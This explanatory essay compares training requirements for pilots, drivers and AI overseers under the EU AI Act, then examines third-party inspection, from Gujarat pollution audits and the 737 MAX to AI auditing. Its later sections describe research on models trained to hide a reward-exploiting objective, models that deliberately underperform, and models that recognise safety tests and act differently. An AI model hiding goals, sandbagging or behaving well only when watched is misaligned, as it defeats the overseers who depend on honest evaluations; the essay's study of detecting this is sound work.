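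A pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft, to fly an airliner. American rules require airline ground training to cover the engines, major systems such as hydraulics, electrics and flight controls, the operating limits, and normal and emergency procedures. The standard for pilots new to jet airliners is 120 hours of teaching, although the regulator can approve less. An examiner then questions candidates about the systems and tests their flying, usually in a simulator.

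A pilot has to know which parts of the aircraft will stop working if a hydraulic pump fails, but not how to design the pump or program the flight computer. Since 2014, pilots seeking an American airline licence have had to take a preparatory course that covers automation. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand in situations such as a stall or unreliable speed readings. Captains normally return for simulator training or a check every six months.

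These requirements depend on what the manufacturer discloses. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, pilots who already flew the previous model could meet every legal requirement for the MAX by taking a short computer course, with no simulator session. The course left out MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. When the American regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training that covered MCAS.

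### Car drivers

In Britain, a learner driver answers 50 multiple-choice questions, mostly about road signs, rules and safe driving, and has to spot hazards in video clips. A few of the questions are about the car itself, such as when anti-lock brakes activate. In the practical test, the examiner asks two questions about vehicle safety, such as how to check that the brakes are working. A candidate who gets both wrong receives one minor fault, which is not enough to fail, and most drivers never take another test after they pass.

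Other people inspect a car's internals on the driver's behalf. Regulators approve the design before a model goes on sale, and garages test each car every year once it is three years old. This arrangement dates from when drivers operated cars rather than supervising them. In most countries, someone with an ordinary licence can now buy a car that steers itself on a motorway. They need no extra training, though they must take over within seconds if the car makes a mistake.

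### Article 4 and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and sell them or put them into use under their own name, from deployers, which use them at work. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to both. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's first chapter, which defines AI literacy, without mentioning programming, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm.

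Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this responsibility to itself and the member states. The European Parliament and data protection authorities objected, arguing that organisations should keep a direct duty, according to Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the legislators kept the duty but softened it.

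The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI systems on their behalf. They must take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

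The clerk's employer has to make a suitable effort to train her, but doesn't have to ensure that she learns. If the firm runs a sensible course on its payments system and she learns little from it, the firm has probably still complied. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) advises organisations to document their training, but says they need not certify each person's competence. People who use a chatbot at home have no duty, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

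### What Article 14 asks of a system and Article 26 of an employer

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and education, and safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. A program that pays suppliers' invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would cover the clerk. The stricter rules would give more protection or more responsibility to a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants.

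The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, with invented examples for the recruiter.

| Article 14 | The recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | Knows that it underrates people with career breaks, and notices when it gives every applicant on one day the same score |
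| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Reads some applications before looking at their ranking |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 compares applicants and doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Interviews somebody it ranked near the bottom |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Halts the automatic rejection letters |

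The first and third items come closest to knowledge of the internals. They are more like what Klein's petrochemical operators knew about how a system fails than like the theory in a reactor examination. The duty falls on the provider, which must make this understanding possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether the recruiter has it.

When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same face.

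The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The accident and intrusion reports suggested that supervisors need knowledge, access, time and authority. Article 26 covers knowledge, through competence and training, and authority. It requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, but does not give the overseer a right to read them. It also doesn't mention time, unless that counts as support. Even a well-trained recruiter with two hours to check 300 rankings has only 24 seconds for each.

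Article 26 also requires deployers who control a system's input data to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody has to notice the problem, but the overseer does not have to find its cause.

### When each duty applies

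| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in its present wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They would otherwise have applied to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

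The duties may never apply to older systems in private use. If a company puts a CV-ranking system on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 will apply to it.

Aircraft remain under aviation law, and regulators writing new rules for AI safety components in aircraft must take Article 14 into account. The aviation provisions do not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 26, so licences still govern pilots' competence. Machinery has also moved to its own legislation, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements there by August 2028.

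### Guidance on how much to learn

None of the three articles requires anyone to know how to program, what a model's parameters are or how its developers trained it. An employer could infer from the general wording that its overseers need some of this knowledge to be competent.

The Commission's questions and answers on the original Article 4, published in May 2025, treat knowledge of how AI works as a small part of AI literacy. According to the National Law Review, they advise organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what opportunities and dangers those systems bring. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* adds that organisations should adapt the teaching to their own role, the risk of their systems and their employees' technical abilities. Organisations can keep their own records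 of training and need not issue certificates.

The Commission did not set a syllabus. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) reports that people who use only generative AI still need to learn about risks such as hallucination (the invention of false information), and that staff who work with high-risk systems may need to learn more. For most users, this means knowing where AI fails, and that kind of knowledge had the better record in experiments on AI advice.

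There is less guidance on what the overseer of a high-risk system should know. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers which systems count as high-risk and leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Such guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. For now, employers have no official answer on whether a recruiter needs an afternoon of training or a month.

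### Evidence that requirements work

No randomised trial has compared reactors run by licensed crews with reactors run by unlicensed ones. American reactors had far fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns in the late 1990s than in 1980. Better training may have helped, but plants also improved their control rooms, procedures and maintenance in those years, so the figures can't show how much of the drop was due to training, let alone to the theory in the examination. The studies that Rouse and Morris reviewed give some reason to doubt the value of the theory papers. The simulator test is easier to defend because it examines something close to the job.

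Researchers have tested driver education in randomised trials, though these covered extra teaching for people who already had licences. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, a Cochrane Collaboration review by Ker and colleagues (2003), combined such trials and found no evidence that the courses prevented crashes or injuries. This shows that a course can sound sensible and still fail to make driving safer. The trials provide little evidence on whether drivers need to know how cars work, because the courses mostly taught driving.

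The AI Act has no such record, because Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet and nobody has shown that training under Article 4 works. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires employers to test their supervisors, but an employer could do so with planted errors, as in a reactor simulator. It could mix 20 known mistakes into a month of rankings, then count how many the recruiter catches and how many sound rankings she wrongly overrules.

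### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that research does not support their assumption that people can do the overseeing. People who work with an algorithm often defer to its bad advice, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong to. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and shift the blame for its mistakes from those who built or bought it to the supervisor.

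The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes a similar complaint about Article 14, that "it assumes human oversight works." The experiments on AI advice give this objection a good deal of support. Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes did not reliably help them recognise those mistakes, yet Article 14 asks overseers to "remain aware" of over-reliance as if awareness would mostly prevent it.

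Defenders of the Act can reply that it never treats oversight as a sufficient safeguard. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise say that oversight is not a catch-all and depends on the overseer having enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to see when something is wrong. On this view, Green's evidence is a reason to give overseers better training and more power. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, also wants the human in the loop to have "a real job".

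The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer proposes. Under the AI Act, however, adding a human has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, so the provider still has to meet all the other requirements. Read literally, Article 14 also means that a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee should not be on sale.

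Green proposed that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that evidence supports its plan for human oversight, and let the public scrutinise its case. The Act requires less. Outside bodies may have to assess biometric systems, but providers assess their own systems for the other listed uses, including recruitment. A provider could describe a stop button and a training course without measuring how many mistakes an ordinary recruiter catches. Green's objection therefore seems right about untested oversight, but it does not show that tested oversight is worthless.

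### Harm, time and help

Severity of harm explains some of the differences between these rules. A reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate, and the AI Act reserves its stricter duties for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. But road crashes kill far more people than reactors and airliners do, and drivers have to know the least. Each crash usually harms only a few people. The number of people to train evidently matters too, because teaching tens of millions of drivers as much as a pilot learns would cost an enormous amount.

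Knowing how a machine works inside is most valuable when a person has minutes to think but no expert can arrive soon enough. Reactor operators and pilots are often in that position. Airliners used to carry a specialist, the flight engineer, but from the 1980s manufacturers designed most new ones for two pilots, who had to manage the systems themselves with the help of computers. The knowledge is less useful when there is no time to think or when help is available. A driver with one second to avoid a collision can't reason about the brakes, so practice and automatic systems are more useful than a diagram. If the engine merely loses power, she can usually pull over and phone a garage.

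New reactors may test this explanation. Under rules the NRC proposed in October 2024, operators of designs that can handle an accident without human action would not need individual licences from the commission. Their employers would train and examine them under a general licence. These reactors are still hazardous, but their operators do not have to prevent harm within minutes.

By the same reasoning, a recruiter hardly needs to know how a ranking model works inside, because she usually has days to act and her employer can call the provider. But while a driver whose engine loses power knows to call the garage, an unfairly low ranking looks just like a fair one. The recruiter therefore needs to have read some of the applications herself to know when to ask for help.

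## How well inspection by specialists, auditors and tools works

British drivers can leave their brakes to a garage partly because a government agency supervises the garages that carry out the annual test. A recruiter who sends a doubtful ranking to the system's provider, or a clerk who relies on an audit of her payments program, also needs the inspector to check carefully and report honestly. The best evidence on whether inspectors check carefully and report honestly comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers had engineers repeat the inspectors' measurements.

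### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

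*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. Proper measurements at a textile factory, by far the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the readings.

The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. For the rest, they changed the following:

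- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the engineers also repeated some readings at factories that still chose their own auditors. The table shows how many readings of dust in chimney gas fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

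| | According to the auditor | According to the repeat measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had evidently been reporting false figures to keep factories out of trouble. Across all pollutants, they reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but only 56% were within it in the repeat measurements. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five.

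Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory was not its customer. A difference in skill therefore doesn't explain the result. These auditors already had the instruments and the training, so more training in chemistry would not have made their reports accurate.

The factories under the new rules then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The audits worked because the regulator had the authority to act on them and used it, and the worst polluters had the most to lose from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution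 at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the engineers who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors. In both groups, about three in ten factories filed no audit. The regulator approved a version of the new system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the regulator's guidelines now require random assignment.

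Goldman's advice to look for signs that an expert has a stake in the conclusion would have helped the Gujarat regulator. An auditor of a payments program has no single quantity like dust to report, but a second firm could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests. The firm that relies on the audit would not need to learn to program if it knew who had chosen the auditor and who had repeated the tests.

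### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but in American aviation some of the people who check a new aircraft work for its manufacturer. Congress set up this arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of the certification work to companies such as Boeing.

MCAS, the software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was first designed to move the plane's tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and key staff at the FAA did not learn of the change. *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the American transport department's inspector general, concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process and still ended up with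 "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* was harsher. According to Good Morning America, the committee thought that two fatal crashes of "a compliant airplane" in less than five months proved the system "fundamentally flawed". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee also blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

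A panel of outside safety experts defended delegation. It wanted some changes but considered the process effective and a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel had a point, because the same process approved many aircraft that have flown safely for decades, and nobody investigates those approvals. A later panel examined how companies use their delegated powers. The FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

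Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on aircraft, so the MAX case can't show that independent inspectors would have caught the fault. They would also have needed to learn that Boeing had given MCAS more power over the tail. Boeing's engineers were well placed to know that, but they worked for a company that wanted the aircraft approved quickly. An inspector who works close to the manufacturer sees more but has more reason to keep quiet, and the companies that make AI models now face the same difficulty.

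### What a researcher does to a model

An aircraft's engineers can at least consult its drawings. A language model has none, so interpretability researchers have to find out by experiment what its parameters do. Suppose that a model sorts invoices and keeps marking those from new suppliers as suspicious. A researcher might proceed as follows:

1. She gives the model a few hundred invoices and records the numbers it computes on the way to each answer. The model works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next.
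2. She searches those lists for a pattern that appears with new suppliers but not with established ones.
3. She predicts what the model would answer without the pattern.
4. She removes the pattern, or adds it to an invoice from an established supplier, and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes as she predicted.

The last step matters because the pattern might not affect the answer. For instance, new suppliers may send longer invoices, and the pattern might only reflect their length. If removing the pattern doesn't change the answer, she has found a coincidence, or at most a small part of the cause.

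### Finding an objective that somebody planted

Inspectors' skill is hard to measure when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic solved this problem by deliberately training a fault into a model. Developers often train a chatbot using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Marks's group taught a model about supposed quirks of reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit these quirks and not to reveal that it was doing so.

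Four teams of researchers, who did not know the objective, then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's numbers into simpler patterns that people can often recognise. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, much like an ordinary customer, and did not find the objective.

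One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access, since its members may also have been less lucky or less skilled. The three successful teams had the advantage that the training data contained documents describing the quirks. There might be no such documents if a model picked up a bad objective by accident.

In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that do this kind of work. One agent investigated the same model and identified the planted objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of its tests distinguished a model with a planted quirk from one without. Another held many conversations with models and found seven out of ten planted behaviours. With a sample of only ten, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about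 35% to 93%.

The gain from combining attempts is less impressive than it looks. If ten attempts each had a 13% chance of success and failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

But about nine of the ten answers would be wrong, and something would have to pick out the right one. An agent that offers ten suspicions may create much the same problem for its human readers as the clerk who queried too many payments.

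*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports another test of this kind. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones they were. Extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it also caused false alarms because it improved some models that had not been underperforming.

More recent work uses more varied planted faults. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model from outside. Tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not make the investigator more successful.

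### Words that the model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a striking result from looking inside models. It describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns a layer's numbers into a short list of words. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own models.

Let *h* be the list of numbers in one of the model's middle layers at some point in a text. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* would alter the numbers in the last layer, at that point and at every later one. They average these rates of change over 1,000 texts to get a large table, *J*:

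*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*

The table converts the middle layer's numbers into an estimate of what they contribute to the last layer. The model already has a table, *W*, for turning its last layer into words, so the researchers apply that too:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into positive shares that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* would make the model more likely to output, now or later, in an average context. Averaging matters because a measurement on one text would mix the model's general tendencies with how it uses an idea in that text.

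Many of the words the lens lists appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to count to five, the words included "halfway" and "done". The lens also showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code, and that one had recognised that a search result contained instructions meant to hijack it. For a model that, like the one in Marks's exercise, had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". For a model that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

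The lens also showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, a sign that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges AI only by its results, because a model that recognises a test may pass it and then behave differently at work. Medical trials avoid this problem because a tablet can't detect a trial and change its effects.

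Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the structure they are looking for only approximately and incompletely. It finds only ideas that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, although they describe extensions for phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable. Most of what the model computes also lies outside the part that the lens picks out. When they suppressed the part it does pick out, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Because of these limits, a list without alarming words does not show that nothing is wrong.

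Outsiders can check some of this work. The website Neuronpedia has readings for models that anyone can download, and an independent article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Anthropic's own models without access to those models' parameters.

### A verdict, an explanation or a warning

Few clerks will ever read a table of word scores. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is plainer, but it explains the research and does not tell users which answers to doubt.

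A verdict, such as "this version passed", is the easiest inspection result to use. A supervisor only needs to know whether to trust the inspector, what the tests covered, and whether the provider has changed the model since. But if she supervises the model from day to day, she can't learn from a verdict where to look for problems.

An explanation such as "the model rejected this invoice because the supplier is new" seems more helpful than the lens's list of words, but it may be false. The list is especially easy to misread because it shows only which ideas are active, and a person has to work out why. If "trick" appears while a model is reading an invoice, the word could refer to a trick the model is planning or to a suspected trick by the supplier.

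An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Researchers check this by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues can measure how strongly the patterns for two words are present in a layer, then swap the two patterns without changing the rest of the layer. If the clerk's inspector swapped "new" and "established" and the model still rejected the invoice, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. The clerk can't run this test herself, but she can ask whether anyone has.

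A warning such as "this model is often wrong about new suppliers" is the most useful to her on an ordinary day, and this kind of warning did best in the experiments on AI advice. It is also the easiest for her to check, because she doesn't need to know whether the inspector found the weakness by examining the model's parameters or by testing it on 1,000 invoices. If the warning is that eight in ten rejections are mistaken, she can phone 20 rejected suppliers and count how many were rejected by mistake.

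### When an AI inspects an AI

A large model produces far more output than people can read, so other AI systems will do much of the inspection. Anthropic's auditing agents, for example, were versions of Claude examining another model built by Anthropic. Systems with similar training may miss the same faults.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often different language models gave the same wrong answers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A rival company's model may therefore be a less independent inspector than a buyer would expect.

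Inspection by a different method should help more than inspection by a different model. The Jacobian lens produces its word lists by fixed arithmetic, without any judgment of whether the answer was good. A search of the training data may reveal a problem that no conversation would, and a bank statement shows a double payment regardless of any model's assessment. Wheeler's test for compilers relied on the same idea. This independence is easily lost, though. If an AI system reads the lens's word lists and decides which ones matter, its blind spots affect the inspection again.

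Developers can also measure an inspector's failures by planting faults, as Marks's group did. This gives a number where there would otherwise be only an impression, but a modest one. If an inspector misses a share *m* of faults, it will catch all of 20 planted ones with probability

(1 − *m*)²⁰

An inspector who misses 14% of faults has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 planted ones, so an inspector with a perfect score might still miss one fault in seven. The score also applies only to faults like those that somebody thought of planting.

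People could also recheck a random sample of the cases that an AI inspector has passed, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and might find kinds of faults that nobody had planted. They would need to know enough to recognise a fault, so specialists would still be needed, but to check a few hundred cases instead of a few million.

### What the Illinois law lets auditors see

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois rule covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

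Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law covers conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Wilson Sonsini reports that the company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The company may impose security and confidentiality rules.

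That is far more than a customer can see. But the auditor has to establish whether the company complied with the part of the law on its safety framework, a document the company writes to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe the audit this way, while Skadden describes it as covering the company's internal controls and its obligations under the act more broadly. On the narrower reading, a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, much as the 737 MAX was compliant despite its design flaws.

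The company also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Screening for conflicts of interest should help, but Gujarat also had safeguards on paper. Neither random assignment nor repeat inspections appear in the accounts of the Illinois law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Before this, evaluators saw what companies chose to send. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff to review one of Anthropic's risk reports (METR, 2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, only some of which METR had seen.

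METR now has much better access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had desks and computers at Anthropic and could use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share the design in particular cases after an internal review. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object in public without revealing the removed information.

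Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage of its work. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

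The companies were reluctant to offer all this. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

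OpenAI had not announced its evaluators by early October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff who fear for their jobs will tell them less. The Illinois law requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such concerns, but the reports go to the company's own managers.

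Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify, from short examinations of one system to continuous checks that would be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation are some way below the top of that scale.

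The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, is weaker still. Tom's Guide says the signatories committed to independent external auditors, but CNBC quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Neither report mentions records that a company would have to show.

| | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector can see | Who controls publication |
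|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | The factory's emissions | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The company | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The law sets the rules |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data or model design | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
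| OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI | Not yet announced | Evaluators, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| White House accord | The company | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

All the AI arrangements in the table focus mainly on catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or breaking into other companies' computers. The clerk has good reason to want specialists to look for these dangers, because she could never find them herself. But a model could pass all these inspections and still reject honest invoices from new suppliers, and nobody listed in the table is responsible for telling her if it does.
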